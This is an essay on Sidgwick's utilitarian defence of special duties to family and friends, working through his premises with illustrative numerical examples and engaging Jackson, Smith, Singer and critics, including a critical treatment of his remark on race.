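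Sidgwick doubted that most people could replace their strong affection for a few people with an equally strong affection for everyone. If they suppressed these attachments, they would have for mankind only what Aristotle called "a watery kindness", which would do little to restrain their self-love. A man who stopped loving his children more than other children would probably end up caring chiefly about himself, rather than loving all children as he had loved his own.

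Premise 8 goes further, and Sidgwick gives it little support. People plausibly first learn to care about others at home and can extend the habit later, but they can also use their families as a reason to do nothing for anyone else. In the last chapter of the book, Sidgwick himself described how affection can work against wider benevolence. Very few people feel for mankind anything close to what they feel for a wife, a child or a friend. When duty requires someone to sacrifice the happiness of the people he loves for the general good, his sympathy for them discourages him from doing it, and more strongly the more he loves them.

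Even so, Sidgwick didn't want people to feel equal sympathy for everyone. He doubted that training that greatly changed the proportion between what people feel for their families and what they feel for everyone else would make the world happier on the whole. This doubt doesn't depend on premise 7, because it concerns whether such training would be desirable, not whether it is possible. He presumably had in mind the pleasures of close affection, which people would lose if they spread their feelings thinly.

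Premise 9 resembles Mill's remark that only one person in a thousand can do good on a large scale, although Sidgwick mentions lack of knowledge as well as lack of power. He thought it desirable "on this ground alone" that people's strongest benevolent feelings should be limited to a few others. But neither premise 9 nor Mill's remark establishes which few people someone should help. A woman needs the earlier premises to conclude that they should be her own family and friends: she understands them better and enjoys helping them more, and they are likely to care for her in return.

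### The grounds apart from affection

Common sense holds that a man ought to love his children if he can, but that he must feed them whether or not he does. Sidgwick therefore looked for reasons to recognise special claims that would hold even without affection. He admitted that separating these duties from affection was somewhat artificial, since people without affection perform many of them badly.

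His starting point was economic. People get most of what they need by exchanging goods and services, and he thought it generally best to let them exchange on whatever terms they can agree. The law compels a few further services. But people also need many things that they can neither buy nor claim in court, and the duties of kinship, gratitude and pity supply these. His grounds, with the pain of disappointed expectations added from his later summary, are:

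10. Children need years of care and training, and the family seems to be the best, or even the only known, way of providing it.
11. People sometimes fall into need through a sudden calamity, and others can relieve them without discouraging anyone from working or saving.
12. People sometimes need help that they cannot buy.
13. Most people are too selfish to give enough costly help unless they can expect some return.
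14. People come to expect the services that normal affection prompts, and it is painful for them when these don't come.

Children are the most important exception to the rule of free exchange because they have nothing to exchange. Sidgwick thought that society needs "neither too many nor too few" children, and needs adults to feed them, protect them and teach them good habits. The law requires parents to provide their children with necessities up to a certain age, gives them control of the children in return, and sometimes requires the children to support their parents in old age. Morality adds a duty of kindness within the family beyond what a court could enforce.

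Sidgwick reports the view that the family is the best means of raising children as a common belief. In Book III he had allowed that one could plausibly argue for raising them in large institutions, at public expense, under the supervision of physicians and philosophers. He thought nobody could settle the question without studying how people behave in actual societies. He also described parents' duties as the way the present order of society divides the work of raising children among adults. This suggests a reason for special duties that he does not state. If every adult were equally responsible for every child, each might assume that someone else had fed a particular child, and making two people responsible for each child makes this less likely.

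Less intimate ties can have a similar effect. Sidgwick thought that living next door does not in itself create a duty, but that even a trivial circumstance can direct a general claim for help to one person. Anyone on the street with a burst pipe may deserve help, and it seems reasonable for him to ask his next-door neighbour first.

People who disagree about what parents owe their children often argue from the consequences, and Sidgwick took this as evidence that common sense is already partly utilitarian. A couple might disagree, for example, about whether parents should support an idle grown son. The father might say that sons who receive an allowance never learn to work, and the mother that sons without one fall into debt and misery. Each is predicting what would happen if parents in general followed a rule. Sidgwick's reading fits many such arguments but not all, since the mother might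 also say that they should support him simply because he is their son.

Sidgwick limited the duty to relieve need. He held that rich people should not in general give all their spare wealth to the poor, because everyone is happier on the whole if adults, except married women, expect to provide for themselves. But if an unforeseeable calamity leaves someone without the means to escape pain or serious discomfort, he thought anyone who knows of it should help up to the point where further help would reduce overall happiness. If the victim could have foreseen and averted the calamity, the duty is more doubtful, since relieving him may encourage others to be careless.

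This is much stricter than the ordinary view. Sidgwick reports in Book III that many people recognise only a narrower duty to others in general, which is to help when doing so requires no sacrifice, or one very much smaller than the benefit to the recipient. Under his own principle, the giver could have to sacrifice nearly as much as the recipient gains. So premise 11 can require a father to help a stranger even when this makes his own children less comfortable, and it will often conflict with the other premises.

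Premise 12 covers two kinds of help. One is rescue and similar aid in emergencies, when the victim can't buy what he needs on ordinary commercial terms. Some jurists thought that the law should punish a man who lets another drown when he could save him by holding out a hand. Sidgwick left the legal question open, but he thought that the moral rule against refusing such help obviously promotes happiness. The other kind is advice and support in the most private difficulties of life, such as a failing marriage. People will accept this help only from real friends, so they can't hire someone to provide it.

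Friendship is useful, but it is hard to make it a duty, since it loses its charm when the feeling isn't spontaneous. Sidgwick thought that common sense reflects both facts. People feel a sympathy close to admiration for strong affections, and a regret close to disapproval when these fade. Someone who has professed friendship, however, does take on duties. Sidgwick explained in Book III that such a person has announced that he is willing to make some sacrifices for his friend, so if he refuses to make any, he disappoints an expectation he created.

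Gratitude encourages people to give help that nobody can buy. Sidgwick thought people would provide too few of these burdensome services unless people were generally disposed to repay them. He saw gratitude as an extension of contract, and found no sharp line between returning a kindness and honouring an unspoken agreement.

We are most grateful for kindness that expects nothing in return, and kindness meant only to win our gratitude doesn't deserve it. Yet it would be hard to treat someone as a friend if we expected no gratitude from him. Sidgwick resolved this tension by pointing out that people usually have several motives at once. A woman who sits up with a sick friend may care enough to do it even if she knew he would never repay her, but her generosity may last longer because she vaguely trusts that he would do the same for her.

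Common sense also doesn't settle how much people should repay. In Book III Sidgwick had imagined a poor man who saves a rich man from drowning. Nobody thinks the rich man must pay everything he would have given for his life. But he would seem mean if he gave only half a crown (an eighth of a pound), though this might be generous payment for the effort. Something in between seems right, but Sidgwick could find no accepted principle for setting the amount.

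Later in Book IV, chapter 3, Sidgwick says that a utilitarian would set rewards for good conduct partly by how much good the service does and partly by how hard it is to induce people to perform it. This suggests that the rich man should pay his rescuer enough to help keep poor men willing to attempt such rescues. That may well be more than half a crown, though it is certainly much less than his fortune.

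Sidgwick lists the pain of disappointed expectations as a ground for special duties only in his summary, but he explains it in his discussion of justice. Any disappointment is an evil, and it is worse the more securely the person relied on what he expected. He thought it was many times worse when people generally regard the expectation as normal and reasonable, because then everyone who hears of the disappointment feels less able to rely on others. If a mother leaves her children without explanation, the children next door may feel less sure that their own mother will stay.

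Expectations support whatever custom exists. A man who leaves his money to a hospital disappoints his cousins only where cousins expect to inherit. Premise 14 therefore gives people a reason to keep to a custom while others are counting on it, but no reason to prefer that custom to one that would create different expectations. Sidgwick accepted that people must sometimes disappoint natural expectations for a greater good.

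These grounds support duties to favour particular people, but common sense also permits people to favour whom they like. Sidgwick argued in his pages on justice that people enjoy being free to decide how to use their money and time, and that this freedom encourages them to work. He concluded that, once a man has met the recognised claims on him, others should accept his mere preferences as a legitimate reason for giving more to one person than to another. For example, the man may leave his fishing rods to the friend he likes best without having to show that this friend will enjoy them most.

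### Three lines of argument

Sidgwick summed up his case for special duties in three lines of argument:

- Morality protects the ordinary channels of affection, which matters both because affection makes people happy and because it prepares them for a wider altruism (premises 3 to 8).
- Because these affections are normal, people expect the services that go with them, and it hurts them to be disappointed (premise 14).
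- Even apart from affection and expectation, there are strong reasons in each case for helping the people whose claims we commonly recognise, and not others (premises 10 to 13).

Sidgwick doesn't mention premise 9 separately here, although he had thought it enough by itself to justify limiting our strongest benevolent feelings. He also doesn't separate the grounds that depend on people's limited knowledge, power and sympathy from those that don't.

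All of these grounds concern pleasures that people gain or pains that they avoid when someone fulfils a special claim. Sidgwick thought that this gave the utilitarian an advantage over anyone who treats special duties as self-evident. In Book III he had found no principle for deciding how much parents owe their children, or what to do when duties conflict. For a utilitarian these are questions about how much happiness is at stake, and they have answers even if those are hard to find. He also accepted that none of the grounds is "absolute and conclusive", since each has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it.

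### Comparing a child's comfort with a stranger's need

Sidgwick lists three kinds of pleasure and pain to compare. The first is the pleasure and pain that the service itself would cause or prevent. The second is the pain of disappointed expectation if nobody performs the service, along with any further harm that follows. The third is the pleasure of acting from affection, including the effect on the agent's character of keeping that affection alive.

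Suppose a carpenter has saved ten pounds for a week at the seaside with his daughter, and has told her about it. He then hears that a sudden flood has destroyed the tools of a man he has never met. Without them the man can't work, and his family will go hungry for several weeks. Ten pounds would replace the tools, and nobody else can pay in time. Sidgwick gives no figures for such a case, so the figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

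| | Spend it on the holiday | Give it to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure produced and pain prevented by the service itself | 10 | 40 |
| Disappointment prevented, and the harm that would follow from it | 8 | 0 |
| Pleasures of affection and effects on the father's character | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 43 |

On these figures, the father should replace the tools. His daughter's happiness gets no extra weight because she is his daughter, but the relationship still matters, because she is counting on the holiday and they love each other. These two facts are worth 15 units on her side, against 3 for the father's pleasure in helping the stranger and the stranger's gratitude, a difference of 12. So he should put his daughter first unless the service itself would do at least 12 units more good for the stranger than for her, and here it would do 30 more.

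If his daughter needed the ten pounds for medicine, the service itself might be worth 40 units to her as well, and the total on her side would rise to 55. The father should then buy the medicine. The special claim usually decides the matter when two people's needs are about equal, but usually not when one person's need is much greater.

Now suppose that the river floods every few years and that most tradesmen near it insure their tools. If the father gives the money, some of them may decide not to insure. If this harm comes to 20 units, the total for the stranger falls from 43 to 23, which is 2 less than the total for the holiday. A slightly different estimate could easily reverse such a close result, which fits Sidgwick's remark that the duty becomes more doubtful when the victim could have foreseen the calamity.

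The same method can be applied to the desert island, where Sidgwick found it not self-evident that he owed more to his own children than to an abandoned orphan. If there were food for only one more child, the meal itself would do the orphan as much good as it would do his son. But his son would expect his father to feed him, and they would love each other. The father would therefore have some reason to feed his son first, though a weaker one than at home, where other families would be alarmed to hear that he had fed the orphan first.

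The father is guessing at these figures, and by Sidgwick's account he will guess worse about the stranger than about his daughter, because he has had neither the motive nor the opportunity to study the stranger's needs. The figure for disappointment should also include his small share of the harm fathers would do if they generally broke their word in this way, like each tax evader's share in Mill's example, and that share is difficult to estimate.

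Another stranger will also need help next year. If the carpenter gives up the holiday every summer, his daughter may come to feel that he cares more about everyone else, and he may see less point in working overtime. The harm to her would then grow until it outweighed the good he was doing. This could take much longer for a rich father, who could replace many tools before his daughter noticed a difference.

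Sidgwick wrote that thoughtful rich people had struggled to justify their luxuries ever since Christianity became the established religion of Europe. Economists had made this harder by refuting the comfortable belief that spending on luxuries provides the poor with wages. If the rich gave the money to the poor instead, labourers would be paid to make things for the poor, who would have the gifts as well as the wages. Sidgwick still took seriously only one of the old excuses, the danger of discouraging work and thrift, and he hoped that the better sort of rich people would respond to it by giving more carefully rather than by keeping their money.

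## Which of these grounds depend on human limits

Some of Sidgwick's grounds for special duties hold only because people are ignorant, weak or selfish, while others would hold even for someone with none of these faults.

### A test for limit premises

We can test whether a ground depends on a human limit by imagining an agent who lacks that limit, keeping everything else the same, including other people's limits, and asking whether the ground still gives her a reason to favour her family and friends. Sidgwick, for example, defended gratitude partly on the ground that most people won't give costly help unless they can expect some return. A woman who would give such help without expecting anything back still has a reason to repay the neighbour who mended her roof, because he is as selfish as before and may not help the next person if nobody repays him. She would lose this reason only if everyone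 else became unselfish too.

We also have to distinguish limits from abilities. A woman who stopped enjoying her friends' company would have less reason to favour them because she had lost an ability that makes her life better, not because she had escaped a limit.

Here are the results for the grounds that Mill and Sidgwick gave. The numbers match the list of Sidgwick's premises above.

| Group | Ground | Suppose that the agent | Does it still support partiality? |
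|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's knowledge | People lack the time and foresight to calculate, so they need rules, some of them partial (Mill) | foresees the effects of every act at once | No, except where other people rely on the rules |
| | People know their own needs best, and study the needs of those they love (1, 6) | knows everyone's needs equally well | No |
| Agent's power | Most people can do much good to only a few (Mill; 9) | can help anyone equally easily | No |
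| Agent's motives | People work hardest for themselves (2) | works as hard for anyone | No |
| | People can care strongly for only a few, and learn wider benevolence from them (7, 8) | is equally ready to help anyone | No |
| | Most people won't give costly help without some return (13) | needs no return | No, but she should still repay people who do |
| Agent's own feelings | Affection is one of life's greatest pleasures (Mill; 3) | has none of the limits above | Yes |
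| Recipients or institutions | People return affection, and affectionate help discourages them less (4, 5) | has none of the limits above | Yes |
| | Children need years of care, which families provide (10) | has none of the limits above | Yes, while families remain the best arrangement |
| | People meet sudden calamities, or need help they can't buy (11, 12) | has none of the limits above | Yes for help they accept only from friends; otherwise it favours whoever is in need |
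| | People rely on the services they expect (14) | has none of the limits above | Yes |

A person's power can be limited in how many people she can reach or in how much she can do for them. A woman who could help a stranger abroad as easily as her own sister would no longer have Mill's reason for attending only to the few people around her. But if she had only one free hour, she would still have to choose which of them to help. Only someone with unlimited time and resources could help everybody without having to choose.

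*The Special Obligations Objection*, an online essay on utilitarianism, suggests that people who always tried to be impartial might damage their capacities so badly that they did less good over a lifetime. If people could make themselves purely impartial without this damage, they would lose one reason for partiality, but the essay points out that caring relationships would still matter a great deal to the people who receive the care, such as young children. A toddler, for example, would still want her mother even if her mother had become willing and able to look after every child in town.

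The agent's own pleasure is the hardest ground to classify. It favours a friend over a stranger only because the agent loves the friend and not the stranger, so it may seem to be another case of narrow sympathy. If she loved everyone equally, she would enjoy helping the stranger just as much, and her pleasure would no longer favour the friend. However, being ready to help people is different from loving them. A good nurse looks after all her patients with equal care, but she would still rather spend the evening with her husband than with one of them.

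Even if a person felt warmly towards everyone, she couldn't be friends with everyone, because most people have never met her and cannot return her affection. Sophie Grace Chappell goes further, holding that partial love is itself a very important good and that a policy of distributing it even-handedly "makes no sense and cannot be implemented" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

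James Griffin, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, wrote that nobody can fully flourish without becoming largely partial, and that people can't then enter and leave this partiality at will. The second claim describes a limit on self-control. The first is about what makes life good, so it could be true even of someone who could stop loving her family whenever she chose, and it would give her a reason not to stop.

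The last group includes Sidgwick's defense of the family as the best way known to raise children under existing circumstances, which include the ignorance and selfishness of most adults. If all adults lost these limits, they might find a better way. But one father who lost them alone couldn't change how his society raises children, and his own children would still depend on him.

The needs of recipients are human limits too, but improving the agent doesn't remove them. A small child can attach herself to only a few adults, and a man whose marriage is failing may be too proud to take advice from a stranger. A father still has to deal with his child as she is, however much he knows and however widely he cares.

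Of the five groups, only those about the agent's knowledge, power and motives contain limit premises. Seven of Sidgwick's fourteen premises are in those groups, although the count depends on how one divides his argument. Calling partiality a mere adaptation to human limits therefore leaves out much of his case, including the happiness people find in loving one another and the harm they suffer when someone they rely on lets them down.

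### An hour for a friend or a stranger

An example with invented figures shows how the grounds combine. A man has one free hour. His help would be worth 10 units of happiness to a friend and 15 to a stranger, who needs it more. Because he knows his friend well, he has a 90% chance of giving her the kind of help she needs, compared with 50% for the stranger. He always follows through when he decides to help his friend, but only 60% of the time when he decides to help the stranger.

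| | Friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits in place | 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9 | 15 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.5 |
| Knowledge limit lifted | 9 | 15 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 8.1 |
| Knowledge and motive limits lifted | 9 | 15 × 0.9 × 1 = 13.5 |
| Both limits lifted, affection and expectation added | 9 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 14 | 13.5 |
| The same without the agent's pleasure | 9 + 1 + 2 = 12 | 13.5 |

Lifting the knowledge limit here means that he comes to know the stranger as well as he knows his friend. This nearly doubles the good he can expect to do for the stranger, but he can still expect to do slightly more for his friend. If he instead became reliable without learning more about the stranger, the figures would be 9 for his friend and 7.5 for the stranger. He can expect to do more good for the stranger only when both limits are gone. A ground for partiality can therefore fail without changing what he should do,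 because another ground still supports the same choice.

The fourth row adds three things that don't depend on his limits. He gets 2 units of pleasure from spending the hour with someone he loves, and she gets 1 from his affection. She was expecting him, so going spares her a disappointment worth 2. The example assumes that these 5 units don't depend on whether his help is of the right kind. With them included, helping his friend comes out ahead again, by 14 to 13.5. If he took no pleasure in her company, the total for helping her would fall to 12, and he should help the stranger.

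A lead of half a unit is so small that it would be reversed if the stranger's gratitude were worth even 1 unit. A more useful measure is how much the man's help must be worth to the stranger before he should leave his friend. With both limits in place and the extra 5 units counted, it must be worth more than about 47 units. Without either limit, the threshold falls to about 15.6, or about 13.3 if he also takes no pleasure in his friend's company. On these figures, the grounds that survive still favour his friend, but they justify much less partiality than all the grounds together.

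Common sense often allows more partiality than Sidgwick does. In Lange's example, a man gives an old friend two units of happiness when he could have given a stranger five. On Sidgwick's view, he should choose his friend only when that produces more happiness in total.

### Weak motives, rules and single acts

If we ask which single act is right, we should probably leave out the 0.6 for the man's unreliability. He could help the stranger if he chose to, and it is his own fault if he doesn't. Similarly, a man who owes money can't argue that repaying it would be wrong because he will probably spend it first. Without the 0.6, helping his friend is ahead by 9 to 7.5, because the man still doesn't know what the stranger needs. Once he knows, helping the stranger is ahead by 13.5 to 9, before we count affection and expectation.

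This is less clear when what he does now depends on what he will do later. Suppose he must decide today whether to promise the stranger a visit on Saturday. If he promises and then stays at home, the stranger may have turned down someone else's offer. Philosophers disagree about whether he should make no promise because he would probably break it, or promise and go.

Someone choosing rules for a whole town has a much better reason to count weak motives, since she can't make people follow them. Suppose the townspeople have a thousand free hours between them and all resemble the man in the example, except that they know strangers as well as they know friends. Leaving affection and expectation aside, a rule of helping friends would produce 9,000 units of happiness, and a rule of helping needier strangers would produce only 8,100, because people would break it so often. She should therefore choose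 the rule that favours friends, even though any one townsperson would do more good by actually helping a stranger.

Sidgwick's wording suits an argument about which rules to adopt, because when he wrote about narrow affection and selfishness he was describing "most persons" and "average men", and a rule for everyone has to work for the average person. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should want people to decide mainly by rules. Act and rule consequentialists would still disagree, as they do about Godwin's fire, over whether a townsman acts rightly in following the rule when breaking it would do more good.

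### Jackson's "nearest and dearest" argument

Limited knowledge bears more directly on single acts, at least according to the philosopher Frank Jackson. The "nearest and dearest" objection is that consequentialism leaves no room for the special concern people have for those closest to them. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, answered it with an argument from uncertainty, which runs roughly as follows:

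1. People should do whatever has the highest expected moral utility, counting everyone's good equally.
2. They can usually predict the effects of their actions better for a few people they know than for a large or unfamiliar group.
3. So they will usually do most good, as far as they can tell, by concentrating on a small group.
4. Concentrating on a small group involves forming close personal relationships with its members.
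5. So even a dedicated consequentialist will usually favour particular people.

To find the expected moral utility of an act, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected moral utility = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each *v* is the impartial value of an outcome and each *p* is the probability the agent assigns to it. If help that fails has a value of 0, an hour that the man in the example spends with his friend has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

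Jackson used this standard to say which acts are right, whereas others had used it only to decide what to do. He argued that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind", so the fact that an act would have the best results can't guide someone who doesn't know it. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, illustrates this with Jill, who chooses the drug she believes is more likely to relieve the symptoms, when another turns out to be better. On Jackson's view, she still made the right decision. By the same reasoning, a father can be right to help his son if he had no way of knowing that a stranger would have gained more.

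An agent doesn't have to do the calculation. Heydari Fard explains that Jackson thought people who act spontaneously still act on their beliefs, although they don't consciously review them. Jackson also allowed, as Mill did, that someone may do the right thing for the wrong reason.

The first step of the argument holds without uncertainty. If someone knows exactly what each act will do, every probability is one or zero, and the act with the highest expected utility is the act with the best results. The second step depends entirely on uncertainty, because someone who could predict everything would predict as well for strangers as for friends. Whether the third step requires uncertainty depends on why concentrating on a few people does more good.

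Suppose ten volunteers visit a hundred housebound people. If each volunteer goes every morning to whoever seems to need help most, three may arrive at one house while nobody goes to another. If each volunteer instead takes responsibility for ten people, they avoid this and learn who forgets her pills and who never admits that he is hungry. Both advantages depend on uncertainty about what the other volunteers will do and what people need. But some of the hundred may open the door only to a visitor they know, and the volunteers would have to build that trust even if they could foresee everything.

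The fourth step is similar. Close relationships help people find out what others need, and someone who already knew this would not need them for that purpose. She would still have Sidgwick's other reasons for forming them, which are that people enjoy such relationships and come to rely on them.

Even with the uncertainty, the argument doesn't show which small group someone should choose. A man already knows his own family, so he would lose time by starting with strangers. But a district nurse may know her patients better than her cousins, in which case the argument favours her patients. Uncertainty also reduces the weight of a stranger's need without removing it. Suppose the man has a 0.5 chance of helping the stranger properly and is sure to follow through. Affection and expectation aside, he should leave his friend to help the stranger once his help would be worth more than 18 units to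 the stranger.

It also matters whether the probabilities depend on the agent's beliefs or her evidence. Heydari Fard takes Jackson to mean the probabilities the agent actually believes, even if she ought to believe something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reads him as leaving open whether rightness depends on the agent's beliefs or on the evidence she has. If only beliefs count, a rich man could justify spending everything on his children by never finding out what his money would do elsewhere. Jackson could answer that refusing to find out is also an act, with low expected utility if the man suspects he would learn something useful, but this answer doesn't apply to someone who has never suspected it.

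Heydari Fard also objects that a decision can be rational given the agent's own beliefs and still be blameworthy, as when Jill's watch disappears from her office and she suspects the one African American in the room because of national crime statistics. Partiality based on familiarity can go wrong in a similar way. A landlord who lets his flats only to people of his own background, because he can predict how they will behave, is favouring the people he knows best. Jackson could say that the landlord has left out the harm to everyone he turns away, but then a defence of partiality has to count that harm too.

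A 2003 post on the blog Crooked Timber objects that Jackson needs "bold claims" about how much good people do when everyone looks after their own friends and family. One reason to doubt these claims is that people with the greatest needs may have few friends, or friends as poor as themselves. Lange describes a society of three people in which two become close and so owe each other more. Whenever either of them has to choose between the other and the third person, the third person loses out. If he is also the neediest, the benefit of the other two knowing each other well may not make up for his loss.

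Crooked Timber reaches a similar conclusion without the claim about efficiency. Its author imagines choosing a world without knowing who he will be in it, and thinks he would prefer one where parents love their children and give them special attention over one where everybody tries to maximize happiness. This preference doesn't depend on parents being ignorant, since a child who wants her parents to love her would presumably still want it if they knew every other child just as well.

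Michael Smith's example in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* shows how much Jackson's argument depends on uncertainty. A man called Bloggs can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger. He believes the stranger would benefit slightly more and that the consequences are otherwise the same, but he gives it to his child. Since Bloggs has no doubt about the outcome, Jackson's argument can't justify his choice. Sidgwick's other grounds can't justify it either, because if the consequences are otherwise the same, the child would be no more disappointed than the stranger to be passed over, and Bloggs gets no extra pleasure from giving to the child. Real parents are hardly ever in this position, but if Bloggs did nothing wrong, the reason must be something other than the general happiness his act produces.

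Smith thinks the nearest and dearest objection is best understood as a worry about what would happen if large numbers of people tried to maximize value impartially. They would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would probably be worse off. Better predictions wouldn't remove this worry, because people could foresee all the effects of their actions and still be miserable without the projects they gave up.

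## Limited sympathy and knowledge as sources of moral error

In Book IV, chapter 3 of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick counts people's narrow sympathy and limited knowledge among the reasons they should help their families and friends first. In the next chapter, he names "limitation of sympathy" and "limitation of intelligence" among the reasons commonly accepted rules produce less happiness than they could. So a father's lack of much concern for strangers might justify a rule that he should put his own children first, but it might also be the only reason he and his neighbours believe in the rule.

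### Unconscious utilitarianism

Sidgwick thought that common-sense morality is unconsciously utilitarian. He meant that people's moral opinions tend to follow the effects of actions on happiness, even when nobody has those effects in mind. For example, people expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and they don't expect a diplomat with secrets to keep to be candid.

The same pattern appears between societies. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart had observed that South Sea islanders considered theft a very slight offence because they hardly needed to work to live. Where there was little commerce, people condemned lending at interest because the lender was usually profiting from a neighbour's hardship. Where the law did a poor job of punishing crime, people were lenient about private killings.

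Stewart explained such differences by people's circumstances and knowledge. Sidgwick added sympathy, and thought a lack of it had done at least as much harm to earlier moral codes as a lack of intelligence. People in less developed societies often didn't see how their conduct affected others, but often they saw it and didn't much care. As the average person foresees more and feels for more people, the moral code moves closer to what an enlightened utilitarian would recommend.

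Sidgwick concluded that utilitarianism is "the adult and not the germinal form" of morality. If people had first worked out their moral rules from the consequences, he argued, the connection between those rules and happiness should be plainer in older moral thought, but he found it less plain. Aristotle, for example, confined courage to the dangers of war, as other Greeks did. We can explain this by how much a citizen's happiness then depended on his city's survival, but Aristotle never gave that explanation.

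This evidence is suggestive, but it is easy to find some use for a custom once we know it exists. Sidgwick's examples also include the fact that people stressed chastity more in women than in men. This may have been useful to everyone, or men may have had more influence over the moral code and not had to bear the burden.

### How moral sentiments arise

Sidgwick thought that his case gained support from a theory, widely accepted by his time, about where moral feelings come from:

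1. People come to dislike actions that have hurt or alarmed them. They also dislike, less strongly, actions that hurt their relatives, their allies or others with whom they have a special sympathy.
2. They hold back from hurting other people because they fear resentment, especially their chief's anger and, in religious societies, the anger of the gods.
3. A dislike of other people's pain in general mixes with these fears. It is weak at first and grows as morality develops.

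Pleasure and gratitude lead people to approve of helpful actions. Members of a society have similar natures and live in similar conditions, and each wants to keep the others' goodwill, so their likes and dislikes converge. Parents pass these on to their children, and eventually people forget how these attitudes arose and experience them simply as moral feelings.

On this account, partial feeling comes before impartial feeling. A man resents an injury to his brother at step 1, but an injury to a stranger may not trouble him until step 3. Sidgwick thought the theory partly explained how particular rules and habits arose, but he did not think it explained every moral belief. The only intuitions he still accepted after scrutiny were too abstract to have any visible connection with particular experiences.

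If common rules reflect experience of what makes people happy, a utilitarian might adopt them as "middle axioms", working principles between the principle of utility and particular acts. He would then judge acts directly by their effects on happiness only where the rules were obscure or conflicted. Sidgwick describes this position partly in the words of Mill, who had called the inherited beliefs about the effects of actions "the rules of morality for the multitude". Sidgwick found the position attractive but thought the evidence didn't support it.

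Mill didn't quite hold that view either, since he thought a philosopher should follow the received rules only until he found better ones. But *Utilitarianism* says little about why the rules go wrong, and Sidgwick's list of causes helps a reformer decide which rules to suspect.

### Why common rules go wrong

One cause of moral error is that onlookers sympathise with the person acting as well as with the people he affects. Adam Smith thought moral approval came mainly from sympathy with the agent's passion. Sidgwick didn't go that far, but he thought many moral opinions are a compromise between the two kinds of sympathy and may differ widely from what a utilitarian would prescribe. For instance, if an official gives a post to his son instead of a better candidate from another town, neighbours with sons of their own can easily share the official's feelings, but they have never met the other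 candidate.

Even moral feelings that come entirely from experience of consequences are only as accurate as the average person's understanding of those consequences. Sidgwick thought this understanding had always left out some of the people affected, because in every age the average man's sympathy had been much narrower than the influence of his actions. He thought mistakes about cause and effect had also led people to adopt the wrong moral remedies. For example, villagers who blame newcomers for a fever caused by well water may make it a duty to shun newcomers, while continuing to drink the water. Sidgwick listed other sources of moral error, including false religions, the wish to please superiors, and the influence of religious teachers whose own sensibilities were unusual.

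Sidgwick thought that competition between societies removed some of these errors, because communities with harmful rules were less likely to survive. But he gave two reasons why it could not guarantee good rules. A bad morality is only one disadvantage among many, and probably not the most important unless it is very bad, so a community with good land and strong walls might survive it. A morality could also preserve a community perfectly while doing little to make its members happy.

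Partial rules raise a further difficulty that Sidgwick doesn't discuss here. A tribe may survive better by robbing its neighbours, and competition would then favour intense loyalty within the tribe. But a utilitarian also has to count the neighbours' suffering.

When circumstances change quickly, people can also keep moral instincts that used to help them but now do harm. Even a slight weakening of some common impulse could make the rules that regulate it do more harm than good. Sidgwick added that we see obvious faults in the codes of other ages and countries, so our own probably has similar faults that habit hides from us. He thought we should doubt common opinion if even a small minority disagrees, as long as those people are enlightened and know the effects of the conduct in question. He concluded that utilitarians have an "unavoidable duty" to revise the common rules thoroughly.

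### Telling a good rule from a mere limit

Sidgwick could use the same limits in both ways without contradicting himself, because what causes people to believe in a rule differs from what justifies it. Narrow sympathy may have led people to adopt a rule that happens to be the best one for people with narrow sympathy. But if they would have believed in the rule whether or not it was good, the fact that nearly everyone believes in it is weak evidence for it. The defence of partial rules then has to rest on their effects. Bias can also distort judgments of those effects, since a father who estimates how much good parents do by favouring their own children may not look hard for the children who lose by it.

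Suppose a fishing village has two customs: each family feeds its own old people, and each crew rescues only men from its own harbour. Limited sympathy helps to explain both customs, but it justifies only the first. Families know what their old people need and will reliably provide it, and most old people in the next village have families too. Someone still has to feed the widow who has no children. A crew that passes a drowning stranger, however, knows what he needs and has a boat. Under the custom, the crew's indifference to him becomes permission to leave him there.

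A partial rule is therefore a sound response to a limit if it still does the most good after we fully count the people it leaves out. We should also count the rule's effect on the limit itself. If a rule keeps people's sympathies narrower than they need to be, it does harm that we can easily miss by treating those sympathies as fixed.

### Race in Sidgwick's list

Sidgwick's list of special duties contains a much harder case, where he writes that "perhaps" we owe more kindness to people of our own race "than to black or yellow men". He adds that people in general have a stronger claim on us the more akin they are to us. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, quotes the list as an example of how people have ranked their obligations, in contrast to his own view, in which obligations vary much less with kinship and closeness.

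The passage comes from Sidgwick's account of ordinary opinion, so he may not have been speaking for himself. But he doesn't clearly reject the racial claim when he reaches the utilitarian argument. He discusses family, friendship, gratitude and special need, then says only that "similar reasonings would apply in the case of the others". Schultz (2007) argues that, as a matter of historical accuracy, Mill and Sidgwick could both be described as racist on some plausible understandings of the word.

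Most of these arguments for partiality plainly don't apply to race. A white Londoner knows no more about the needs of a white farmer he has never met than about those of a black sailor who lodges next door, and he can help the sailor more easily. People love particular individuals, and sharing a race with someone doesn't create that bond. Nobody depends on his race the way a child depends on his parents.

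Expectation gives racial preference slightly more support. Where such preference is customary, people of the favoured race will expect it and be disappointed if they don't receive it. But the custom also humiliates everyone else and makes them less secure, and this harm can easily outweigh the disappointment.

The argument from weak motives is more troubling. Suppose the people of a town have a thousand free hours. An hour's help is worth 10 units of happiness to someone of their own race and 15 to someone of another race, who is needier. They always follow through when helping their own race, but only 60% of the time when helping the other. A rule of helping their own race would produce 10,000 units, and a rule of helping the needier people only 9,000. The same kind of calculation supported a rule of helping friends, so the argument seems to justify racial partiality because people are prejudiced.

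A utilitarian can reply that the 60% isn't fixed. If people who grew up with the rule of helping the needier followed it more than two thirds of the time, it would produce more than the other rule, and at 80% it would produce 12,000 units. A rule of racial preference would instead teach each generation to keep its prejudice. A similar reply is less persuasive against partiality in families, because weakening the closeness between parents and children would destroy something valuable that makes both happier. Still, the utilitarian's reply depends on how far people can change, and many critics will think that racial preference would be wrong even if people couldn't change.

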